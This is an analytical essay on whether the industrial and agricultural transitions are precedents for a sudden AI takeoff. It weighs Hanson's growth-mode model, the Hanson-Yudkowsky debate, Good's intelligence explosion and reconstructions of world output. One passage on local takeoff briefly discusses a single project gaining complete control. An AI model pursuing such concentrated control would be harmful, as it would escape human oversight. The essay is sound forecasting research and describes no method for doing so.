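# Industrialization as a precedent for sudden AI takeoff

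## The argument and the different meanings of "sudden"

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Nobody has lived through a takeoff, so writers who want to estimate how long one would last have little direct evidence, and some turn to economic history. On a common reading, humanity has twice moved to a far faster pace of economic growth. The first time was the agricultural transition, the change from foraging to farming that began roughly 10,000 years ago, and the second was the industrial transition, the rise of sustained fast growth that began in Britain and that historians usually date to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Some writers on AI treat both as changes of regime, meaning shifts in the process that produces growth and not merely speed-ups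 within it, and infer that AI could bring another.

The economist Robin Hanson gave the argument a compact form in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Laid out in steps, and with the inferences made explicit, it runs like this:

1. For most of the human past, population and output grew very slowly and at a roughly steady rate.
2. Farming raised that rate many times over, and industry later did so again (60-fold to 250-fold each time, on Hanson's estimates).
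3. Each change was short beside the era before it: the switch to the new economy took less time than the old economy needed to double once.
4. Economies can therefore pass abruptly from one growth mode, a long era in which output doubles at a roughly steady interval, to a much faster one. Nobody has shown that the industrial mode is the last.
5. A jump of that size needs a cause that acts on nearly the whole economy. Machines able to do most human mental work would be such a cause.
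6. So AI could bring another change of regime, and that change could be as short beside the industrial era as industrialization was beside the farming era.

The claims about past growth and the length of each change are historical, so they can be tested against evidence. The expectation of a further jump is an induction from two cases. Hanson suggested that the growth of animal brains, and perhaps of the universe itself, might be earlier members of the series, but he called that part very speculative, so the argument rests mainly on the two human transitions. He was also cautious about the conclusion, writing that another such change "could lie ahead". He thought it foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns one sees. In a comment later that year, he put the chance that the series would *not* continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

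To explain why AI, rather than some other invention, would cause sudden growth, Hanson began with why growth is normally smooth. A tractor has many parts, and making one of them much better improves the tractor only a little. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve even more smoothly. In his view, fire, writing, computers and plastics all left the growth rate of their era about where it was. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly lower the cost of the capital that manufacturers use, and manufacturing made up less than a tenth of American output. AI could have a larger effect because it could replace labour. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and firms could build machine workers in far less time than it takes to raise and educate human ones.

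Hanson himself raised the obvious objection that machines have been replacing and helping workers for centuries without setting off an explosion. In reply, he compared human tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. So far the water has covered a little ground at a time. It has displaced relatively few workers, and in most cases it has greatly raised the incomes of others, because cheaper machine work made the remaining human tasks worth more. The mass-produced car, for instance, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the wages of machinists and designers. But if the ground ahead is a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood a huge number of tasks at once, so a gradual improvement in machines could abruptly change the economy. Hanson expected a plateau because he guessed that the first human-level machines would be emulations, computer models of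 scanned human brains, whose relative abilities across tasks would be close to those of people. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, and his reply is weaker for AI that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, because such AI might take over the tasks on the plateau a few at a time.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the intelligence explosion

Hanson teaches at George Mason University and trained in physics and worked as a computer researcher before turning to economics. His best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 the two debated in blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". The institute later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). By Hanson's account, they agreed, among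 other things, that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that long-run trends are some guide to the future, but not a strong one. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson used the history of farming and industry to forecast a much faster economy without a takeover by one project. Yudkowsky expected a faster and more concentrated change and did not accept farming and industry as precedents for it.

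Yudkowsky credited the idea he was defending to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good did not intend his argument simply as a warning.

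The mechanism in Good's argument is now called *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system repeatedly uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but it does not follow from his definition alone, because a machine might be able to improve its successor even as each improvement becomes smaller and harder to achieve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took the central open question to be the returns on cognitive reinvestment, his name for how much further improvement a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. The explosion happens if these returns hold up, but the process stalls if they shrink fast enough.

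Yudkowsky illustrated how much such a number can matter with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. Had the prompt neutrons alone multiplied by 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium, but the example shows that the speed of a feedback process depends on the delay in each cycle as well as on the gain. Both matter for an AI that has to wait for new chips or experimental results before its next step.

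The argument from history and the argument from self-improvement are separate, but people who discuss takeoff often treat them as one. Yudkowsky warned against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general speed-up of the economy. Hanson's forecast does not require self-improving machines, only machines that do most important mental tasks about as well as people do, and he said it did not depend on how fast their intelligence rises. Industrialization is thus a candidate precedent for the economic speed-up. Because steam engines did not design better steam engines, it is at best indirect evidence for Good's explosion.

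### Four meanings of "sudden"

Both arguments conclude that something will happen suddenly, but a change can be sudden in at least four ways. It can take little calendar time. It can be short compared with the previous era's doubling time, which is how long output took to double. It can break from the earlier trend. Or it can happen mostly in one place or project, which pulls far ahead while everyone else stays roughly where they were. The industrial transition was more sudden in some of these senses than in others.

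People who fear a takeover worry about "sudden" in the sense of concentrated, and a takeoff of this kind is called local. Hanson examined it in a 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. An outside view forecasts a case from the record of similar cases without modelling its details. Britain started the industrial transition, but on his account it did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially more relative to everyone outside it. The gains from industry were therefore fairly concentrated between continents but not between neighbouring countries, and no single firm or workshop came near to running the world. From this record Hanson predicted an economy that doubles every week to a month, with only moderate inequality between early and late adopters of the new technology. Speed and concentration need not occur together, although discussions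 of AI often link them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pairs a fast takeoff with one actor in complete control and a slow one with the usual contest among governments and companies. That pairing is plausible if the whole process takes hours, since rivals would have no time to copy anything, but it needs further argument if the process takes years.

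A break from trend is harder to identify, because it depends on which trend one draws and how closely one looks. In a *discontinuous takeoff*, AI capabilities or output jump well above what earlier trends suggested. In a *continuous takeoff*, growth speeds up, perhaps greatly, but passes through visible intermediate stages. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed testing for this by checking whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. Hanson wrote that new growth modes had appeared "with little warning", and on a chart of world output over seven thousand years the last few centuries do look like a break. The same retrospective reproduces a chart of British output on which the Industrial Revolution doesn't stand out, because the line is a smooth exponential curve. People invented gears, then steam engines, then railways, each drawing on the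 last, and there was "no single moment" at which industrialization happened.

In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson called the change to farming sharp and the change to industry smoother. He suggested that farming had largely substituted for hunting, whereas industry complemented farming, so that progress in one made the other more valuable. If he was right, the industrial transition is the less abrupt precedent as well as the better documented one.

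A process can also be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. The retrospective gives the hypothetical example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate is the same in both years, so a historian who later found the right scale would draw a smooth curve through them. A smooth curve for British output therefore does not prove that people at the time saw the change coming, or that a smooth curve for AI would give much warning.

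That leaves the two senses that concern duration. For calendar time the usual yardstick comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose classes Daniel Kokotajlo restates in a note for the research group AI Impacts:

| Class | How long the takeoff lasts |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

An industrial transition of two centuries is slow by this measure. Someone who reached working age at its start would have died long before its end, as would their grandchildren. The agricultural transition took millennia. Neither resembles a change that is over in a week, so neither is an example of a fast takeoff in the plain sense of the word. Calendar time is also the sense that matters most to anyone who has to respond. Parliaments had several generations to respond to the industrial transition, whereas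 Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about the prospect of having to settle large questions "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

The argument must therefore rely on a relative measure of speed. Hanson compared the length of each transition with the doubling time of the economy it replaced. By his figures, farming economies doubled about every 900 years, so an industrial transition completed in 200 years took less than a quarter of one doubling time. The turn to farming took much longer, a few thousand years, but it was far more abrupt than industrialization by this measure because the population before it had doubled only about every 250,000 years.

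The argument applies the same fraction to the present to forecast an AI transition. Hanson's figure is that output now doubles in about fifteen years, so a transition as abrupt as the industrial one would last a little over three years, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. This conversion, which turns a slow event into a forecast of a quick one, assumes that the length of a transition scales with the doubling time of the economy it ends. That might be true if both depend on how fast people invent things and copy one another. It is less obviously true if transitions take as long as they do because people need time to build factories, train workers and change laws, which don't necessarily speed up when output doubles faster.

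## How a change lasting centuries can count as sudden

Hanson's measure uses three numbers for each transition: the doubling time of the old economy, the doubling time of the new one, and the length of the transition itself. His IEEE Spectrum article gives all three, though the transition lengths are only approximate.

For the foraging era, Hanson used population as a stand-in for output. Over roughly 2 million years, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings. If growth was steady, each doubling took about 230,000 years, which Hanson rounded to a quarter of a million. The change to farming took "a few millennia" and the change to industry "a few centuries". The arithmetic below assumes 3,000 to 5,000 years for the first and 200 to 300 years for the second.

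| | Foraging to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Old doubling time | 250,000 years | 900 years |
| New doubling time | 900 years | 15 years |
| Speed-up | about 250 times | 60 times |
| Length of the change | 3,000–5,000 years | 200–300 years |
| Length as a share of one old doubling | 1–2% | 22–33% |
| Same share of today's 15-year doubling | 2–4 months | 3–5 years |
| Today's doubling time after the same speed-up | about 3 weeks | about 3 months |

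Industrialization was sudden in the sense that, on Hanson's figures, the growth rate rose sixtyfold in two or three centuries, a period in which a farming economy would ordinarily have grown by about a fifth. The change to farming was far more abrupt, since a foraging population would have grown by only about 1% while it happened. Both changes took much less time than one doubling at the old growth rate, as Hanson claimed. By the same measure, an AI transition as abrupt as industrialization would last several years, and one as abrupt as the change to farming would last a few months.

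### The 2008 forecast

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the world economy would begin to double annually within three years of noticeably departing from its usual fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in two more years. In *Outside View of Singularity* he wrote that the transition would take "a few years at most", after which the economy would double every week to a month.

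The few years follow from the ratios in the table, but the week to a month does not. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. Million-fold growth in two years also requires a doubling time shorter than three months, because doubling every three months for two years multiplies the economy by only 256. Hanson probably used a different starting point, taken from the paper where he first worked out the idea.

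### The model behind the ratios

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as a few growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. According to an analysis from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, he was the first to study output, not just population, over such a long period. Most of his data came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had inferred early output from population estimates. The figures below come from the paper's May 2000 revision.

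Hanson tried two ways of combining the growth modes. The simpler was to add them, as if several economies had grown side by side without affecting one another. The best fit had four modes: foraging, which doubled every 230,000 years; farming, which doubled every 860 years; a mode that doubled every 58 years and became the largest in 1730; and industry, which doubled every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. Hanson had trouble interpreting the 58-year mode, which seemed only to make the change from farming to industry more gradual than adding those two modes alone would allow.

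He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, because the two modes substitute for each other. An *a* between 0 and 1 makes it more gradual, because the modes complement each other. The fit gave an *a* of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. It also gave a doubling time of 6.3 years for a fully established industrial mode. The world had not reached that rate because, on this model, the transition was still going on. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives a doubling time of about five weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives nine days, which is close to "a week to a month".

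This formula also gives the length of each transition. The growth rate takes roughly 6.3/*a* doublings of the new mode to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the old rate and the new one. For farming that is about 2,400 years, or 1% of a foraging-era doubling, which agrees well with "a few millennia". For industry it is about 430 years, or nearly half of a farming-era doubling. Since the fitted midpoint is 2020, growth would not get nine tenths of the way to its new rate until the 2230s. That is hard to reconcile with Hanson's 2008 statement that each switch "was completed" in much less than one old doubling.

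The output data also count against such a long transition. In the fitted curve, the doubling time of world output falls from about 19 years in 1950 to about 14 in 2003, but Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that growth over those years was relatively steady, with little sign of a recent acceleration. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years is therefore easier to defend than starting from 6.3, and it changes the forecast doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

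Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time varied from text to text. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list announcement from June 1998 (Hanson 1998), put it between one month and four years. In the May 2000 revision, the added-up modes gave four candidates of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, one for each earlier speed-up, while the formula with *a* gave 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) gave only "days, not years" and described even this as weakly suggested by the data. The four-year candidate comes from the awkward 58-year mode. If the step from 58 years to 15 was a real change of mode, such a change can be as small as a fourfold speed-up.

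Yudkowsky, citing the 1998 paper, attributed to Hanson a prediction of doubling times "between a month and a year". That range lies within the spread of Hanson's early figures but matches neither the announcement nor either of the two models in the revision. Yudkowsky objected that nobody's state of knowledge should permit so specific an answer, and that a forecaster who relies on one preferred reference class (the set of past cases he treats as similar) "claims to know too much". He admitted that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspect way to argue, but Hanson's own candidate doubling times support the complaint, since they run from 1.3 weeks to four years, a 160-fold spread. The added-up modes alone give an 80-fold spread, because the past speed-ups in that model differ so much in size. Switching to the formula with *a*, which fits the data about equally well (an average error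 of 1.7% against 1.8%), brings every candidate below three weeks.

### Why a much faster economy nearly always looks sudden

If a small sector doubles every 15 years inside an economy that otherwise doubles every 900, and neither affects the other, the sector goes from a tenth of the total to nine tenths in a little under a century, or about 11% of the old doubling time. By Hanson's measure this is very sudden, even though the sector grows at a constant rate throughout. The transition takes about six of the sector's doublings, which fit within one doubling of the old economy whenever the sector grows more than about seven times as fast.

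Given Hanson's speed-up of 60 to 250 times, we should expect a transition shorter than one old doubling time unless something made the change unusually gradual. The short transition therefore adds little independent evidence that history moves in jumps. We could just as well measure the change against the new era's doubling time, which makes industrialization look slow. It took two to three centuries, or 13 to 20 doublings at the modern rate, while two economies growing side by side would have needed about six.

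The forecast for AI therefore depends heavily on the size of the next speed-up. If the old and new economies grow separately, a growth mode 60 times as fast as today's would take over in about a year and a half. One that only cut the doubling time from 15 years to four would need about 35 years. The relative measure doesn't help to choose between these cases, and only the first would seem sudden to the people living through it.

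By the same reasoning, people could in principle get early warning, because a sector that ends up dominating the economy has to grow quickly while it is still small. Hanson looked for such sectors and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He considered the match with the industrial mode's growth rate only weak evidence that science drives that mode. If it does, though, people could have seen the new pace in the number of journals some 150 years before the industrial mode became the largest part of the fitted economy. He also pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, as a hint that much faster growth might be possible next.

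### Choosing the dates

The length of a transition depends on the dates chosen for its start and end, and historians choose them knowing how things turned out. Textbooks commonly date the British Industrial Revolution from 1760 to 1830. Others would start with the slower growth before the factories, or wait for the new pace to spread beyond Britain. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson gave 1600 to 1900 as the period of acceleration.

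| Dates for the industrial transition | Length | Share of a 900-year doubling | Same share of a 15-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1830 | 70 years | 8% | 14 months |
| 1600–1870 | 270 years | 30% | 4.5 years |
| 1600–1900 | 300 years | 33% | 5 years |

With any of these dates, industrialization took less time than the economy took to double in the farming era, so that part of Hanson's claim holds. But the implied length of an AI transition varies about fourfold depending on the dates used.

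The shortest dating doesn't really fit Hanson's argument, because world output was not yet doubling every 15 years in 1830. The starting point is a bigger problem. If world output already doubled in about a century in 1750, as he wrote, then the regime of 900-year doublings had ended before the textbook Industrial Revolution began. At the 1750 pace, the two centuries to 1950 amount to two full doublings, which is too long to count as sudden. The transition is short relative to the doubling time only if it is measured against the long-run average of the farming era and includes the earlier acceleration.

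The figure for farming changes even more. *Testing My Growth Model* describes growth accelerating smoothly from around 100,000 years ago to nearly its full farming rate about 5,000 years ago. Those 95,000 years are 38% of a foraging-era doubling, whereas "a few millennia" had given 1 or 2%. These dates fit Hanson's hypothesis in the post that the farming and industrial transitions were about equally smooth. Both then imply that the next transition would take five or six years, in line with his prediction of a change "within five years". But his earlier fit had made the farming transition much sharper than the industrial one. The measure can shift by a factor of twenty or more when the same person revises the dates, so it is a poor guide to whether the next transition would take months or years.

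### Two cases

Even if everyone agreed on the dates, we would have length estimates for only two transitions. Hanson counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, and one of his three estimates in weeks depends on comparing the doubling of brain size with the doubling of a human economy. But he had no figure for how sharp the change from brain growth to economic growth was.

Hanson's doubling time for the foraging era is also uncertain. For the time before 10,000 BC, he used two population estimates: about ten thousand people at 2 million BC, and about half a million somewhere between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he placed at 750,000 BC. The genetic evidence does not rule out exponential growth over this period, but it does not establish it either. A population that stagnated for long stretches and grew in bursts could also fit both estimates, in which case the doubling time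 of a quarter of a million years would be an average rather than a steady rate.

In a draft circulated in March 2000, Hanson fitted the formula with *a* and found an early mode that doubled every 130,000 years. The change to farming would still look abrupt by comparison, but if the farming economy doubled every 900 years, the speed-up would be only about half as large. The recent data also depend partly on judgement. DeLong's series included a "somewhat arbitrary" fourfold allowance for better products since 1800, and Hanson used a version without it to check how sensitive his model was.

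Hanson tested his model by refitting it to data that stopped in 1900. The added-up modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The formula with *a* predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the transition to industry about 40 years too late compared with the full data. He concluded that the model estimated growth rates more reliably than dates. The result is respectable, but the industrial mode was already well under way by 1900, so this tested only whether the model could continue a transition that had started.

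Predicting the industrial mode from the farming one would be harder. A forecaster in 1700 who knew Hanson's method and figures would have had only one earlier transition to work from. Applying that transition's ratios to a 900-year doubling time gives a new mode that doubles every three and a half years, after a transition of 11 to 18 years. The doubling time actually fell to about 15 years, and the change took centuries. The forecaster would have been right that a huge acceleration was possible, but wrong by a factor of four about the new pace and by more than a factor of ten about the length of the transition.

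Hanson's dates for the next transition are just as imprecise. In IEEE Spectrum he counted nine doublings of the economy in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make the next transition overdue. When he used the sixteen doublings of brain size instead, he got a date of around 2075.

In his collected LessWrong comments, *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Brian Holtz doubted that anyone could infer a law from two transitions. He suspected that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that something simple lies underneath. Ege Erdil replied that one can't assume the present growth rate will continue forever either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some kind of model. Erdil is right that assuming steady growth also needs justification. Two past accelerations are a reason to take a third seriously, but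 a much weaker reason to believe a particular number of weeks or years.

All these ratios also assume that history divides into eras with roughly steady doubling times. According to *a note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, the fast growth of the modern period could have come from a new growth mode or from continuous acceleration. If growth accelerated continuously, there was no fixed earlier doubling time to compare the transition with.

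## Whether world output figures show a sudden break

Estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, are one way to tell whether growth jumped during industrialization or only kept speeding up. If growth jumped, it should have departed sharply from its earlier path around 1800. But nobody measured world output at the time, so economists have had to reconstruct it, and their methods limit what the figures can reveal.

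### How economists estimate early output

DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, calculated world output by multiplying population by an estimate of average income. He took the population figures from the economist Michael Kremer. In the data from 1820 to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. DeLong assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth, so both factors in his output estimates for that period come from population data.

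According to Hanson, economists already had reasonable output figures for roughly the last century, and for the period up to about 1500 because most people then lived close to subsistence. DeLong's formula filled the gap from 1500 to 1850, when an industrial break should appear.

The formula can itself produce growth spurts. In DeLong's preferred series, world output grew by almost 0.6% a year between 1300 and 1340, faster than in the first half of the eighteenth century. Population grew by only 0.07% a year over the same period, so nearly all of the spurt comes from the formula's estimates of income per person. In another of his series, which holds income per person constant before 1500, the spurt disappears.

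Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, rejected the formula because it applies a relation from an era of rising incomes to an era when most people stayed near subsistence. The formula also implies that average income rose between the years 1 and 1000, whereas the economist Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall. Roodman preferred Maddison's figures, but he had to fill gaps too. For 10,000 BC he multiplied 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year to get $1.6 billion. Between Maddison's early dates he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his average income drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

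The population figures are also uncertain. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six datasets and described the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Authors usually adjust older estimates, themselves adjusted from still older ones. In a widely copied 1978 atlas, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. Published totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but DeLong warned that this agreement doesn't mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". One author he cited put the population around 5000 BC at about eight times everyone else's figure, which would move most of the early growth to before that date. Roodman adopted error ranges of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

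### What the gaps between data points hide

DeLong's series has figures for one million, 300,000, 25,000, 10,000, 8000 and 5000 BC, and then roughly one for each millennium until 2000 BC. From 1650 the figures are 50 years apart, and from 1850 they are 25 years apart or closer.

Two data points give only the average growth between them. In DeLong's series, output rose about 19%, from $0.43 billion in 8000 BC to $0.51 billion in 5000 BC. It could have grown steadily by 0.006% a year, or stood still for 2,800 years and then grown at fifteen times that rate for the last two centuries. If the faster growth had continued, the next data point would show that something had changed, but not whether the change took one generation or a hundred. If it had stopped, the figures would show nothing unusual. Hanson's statement that the change to farming took "a few millennia" is therefore nearly as precise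 as these figures allow.

An error in a single figure can distort the trend as much as missing data can. On the population numbers that DeLong used, the human population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth appears to have accelerated well before industrialization. But if the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times the estimate, which is within the error range, the doubling time was about 1,670 years before that date and 2,030 years after it, meaning that growth slowed. Christiano has accepted that an error of this size is plausible.

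### The four-to-one doubling test

Christiano's test is whether a four-year doubling of output is completed before the first one-year doubling, and the same four-to-one ratio can be applied to doublings of any length. Kokotajlo used it to ask whether world output has ever doubled in *n* years without having already doubled within 4*n* years. He took DeLong's preferred series, calculated for each date how long output had taken to double, and looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long.

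He found one clear case and one likely one. In the clear case, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC after growing by only about 80% over the previous four thousand years. In the likely case, output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so the test requires an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. At the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The data for that period are sparse, but 45,000 years is well over the limit, and the date fits the beginning of farming.

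The first case depends heavily on DeLong's estimate of output in 4000 BC. If output was 12% higher, it had doubled over the preceding four millennia, and the test would instead identify a slightly slower doubling that began around 5000 BC. These figures support an acceleration somewhere in the early farming era, but they don't establish in which millennium it happened.

Kokotajlo also noted a near miss. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, because it fell between 1100 and 1300. This doesn't count as a sudden break, since output had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200. The fall comes from DeLong's income formula and does not appear in the series with constant income before 1500.

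Industrialization does not qualify. The table applies the same test to several starting dates, assuming steady growth between DeLong's data points.

| Doubling | Years taken (*n*) | The 4*n* years before | Growth in those earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 to about 3040 BC | 960 | about 7820 to 4000 BC | 1.8-fold |
| 1700 to 1809 | 109 | 1264 to 1700 | 2.9-fold |
| 1750 to 1827 | 77 | 1442 to 1750 | 2.6-fold |
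| 1800 to 1848 | 48 | 1607 to 1800 | 2.3-fold |
| 1850 to 1884 | 34 | 1714 to 1850 | 3.4-fold |
| 1950 to 1963 | 13 | 1898 to 1950 | 3.9-fold |

In every row except the first, output had already more than doubled in the earlier period. For example, the doubling that began in 1800 took 48 years, while the doubling that ended in 1800 took about 133 years, or 2.8 times as long. For starting dates between 1700 and 1950, that ratio peaks at about three, for a doubling that began around 1780. Growth became many times faster over the whole period, but it passed through intermediate speeds, so it counts as a continuous takeoff.

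This result depends on the choice of four as the threshold. With a threshold of two and a half, the industrial transition would have counted as a break. The figures are also too coarse to be certain, because the doubling from 1800 to 1848 fits between two of DeLong's data points. If output had stood still until 1820 and then doubled by 1850, industrialization would have met even the four-to-one standard. Nobody claims that it happened this way, but DeLong's series alone can't rule it out.

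Part of the acceleration after 1800 comes from DeLong's assumption about new kinds of goods. His preferred series includes a fourfold allowance for them, all of it after 1800. With the allowance, growth rises from 0.6% a year in the half-century before 1800 to more than 1.4% in the half-century after. Without it, growth rises only to about 0.75%, and the doubling of output that began in 1800 takes 77 years instead of 48. Most of the sharpest step in the industrial record therefore depends on the allowance. DeLong may be right that people gained far more from new products than ordinary statistics show, but people also gained new products before 1800, as Roodman pointed out, and starting the allowance in 1800 makes that year look like a turning point.

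### Was industrial growth above the trend?

The doubling test compares each doubling with the ones before it. Another approach is to fit a trend to all of history and see whether the industrial era departs from it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the doubling time of world output against its size, using DeLong's series without the allowance for new goods. If growth were exponential, a world economy twice as large would add twice as much output each year. In these data it added about 2.8 to 3.4 times as much, so the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output raised to the power of 0.5 to 0.75. Growth that speeds up in this way as the economy gets larger is called hyperbolic.

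On such a chart, the industrial transition lies "almost perfectly on trend", according to AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020). The group called its analysis "very crude" and said that it had no considered view on the question. A rough calculation suggests caution, because growth sped up more than the trend predicts. In the series the group used, output grew about 5.5-fold between 1700 and 1900. With an exponent between 0.5 and 0.75, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, but growth in the last quarter of the nineteenth century was almost five times as fast as in the half-century before 1700. Growth rates on the chart span five orders of magnitude, so a discrepancy of this size is hard to see.

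Roodman measured the discrepancy properly. In his model, the growth rate of gross world product *Y* is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

where *s* and *δ* are constants and *B* sets how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving *δ* and the shocks aside, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over three times the length of the first, and that is why his model projects infinite output, with a median date of 2047. He did not take this literally.

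Because Roodman's model includes random shocks, he could use it to estimate how unusual output was in a given year. In a post for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, he described fitting the model only to data up to 1700, simulating many possible futures, and comparing them with actual output in 1820. That output, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile, so the model gave only about a 5% chance of growth that fast. He then added the 1820 figure, refitted the model, and repeated the comparison for 1870 and later dates. Output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913.

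A single result at the 95th percentile would not be remarkable among the fourteen dates Roodman tested. Three high results in a row are harder to dismiss, because if his model were right, three given dates would all land above the 90th percentile only about once in a thousand tries. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth "broke with the past". The four figures since 1990, by contrast, are all low in the model's predicted range, because world growth has recently been slower and steadier than a hyperbolic trend implies.

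This is the best evidence in the output data for an industrial break, but it shows only that growth exceeded one fitted curve for about a century. It doesn't show when between 1700 and 1820 the excess began, and growth might have exceeded a different curve by less. It is also consistent with the result of the four-to-one test, since growth can run well above a trend for a century without any doubling being four times as fast as the one before.

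### Garfinkel's two readings

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel went back to the sources behind these curves to examine a claim associated with Kremer's work, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He compared two readings of the industrial era. In the first, which he called stable dynamics, the same process operated throughout. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people, so growth sped up in the industrial era because the economy had become large. In the second, a phase transition, the process itself changed when a barrier to growth fell or a new feedback loop began, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow to fast growth.

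Garfinkel found very little support for the first reading, mainly because the data are so poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he saw almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He also did not claim that the figures prove a phase transition. When he fitted a curve to population data up to 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth, and he added that the data were too bad for the result to matter much. He favored a phase transition mostly because of what economic historians have written and how different farming and industrial economies look.

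Christiano agreed about the early data but drew a different conclusion. Throwing out the figures between the years 1 and 1500 removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but it also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against it, since growth in that period was slow for a hyperbolic trend. We are then left close to our prior beliefs, and Christiano thought a smooth but noisy acceleration was the simpler starting point. A history of three eras, each with its own steady growth rate, needs more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He suspected that people take the three eras seriously only because of the same kind of historical folklore that Garfinkel distrusted in the population figures. Since 1500, when the data are best, growth has accelerated over centuries in a way that three steady eras fit badly.

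Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, which would make *B* equal to 1. But any *B* above zero produces accelerating growth, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, so evidence against a *B* of 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. Roodman also objected to comparing curves without specifying how large and how independent their errors should be, because any curve can then fit any history. But he was open to Garfinkel's main conclusion. His own model could not explain the industrial era as noise, and he allowed that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

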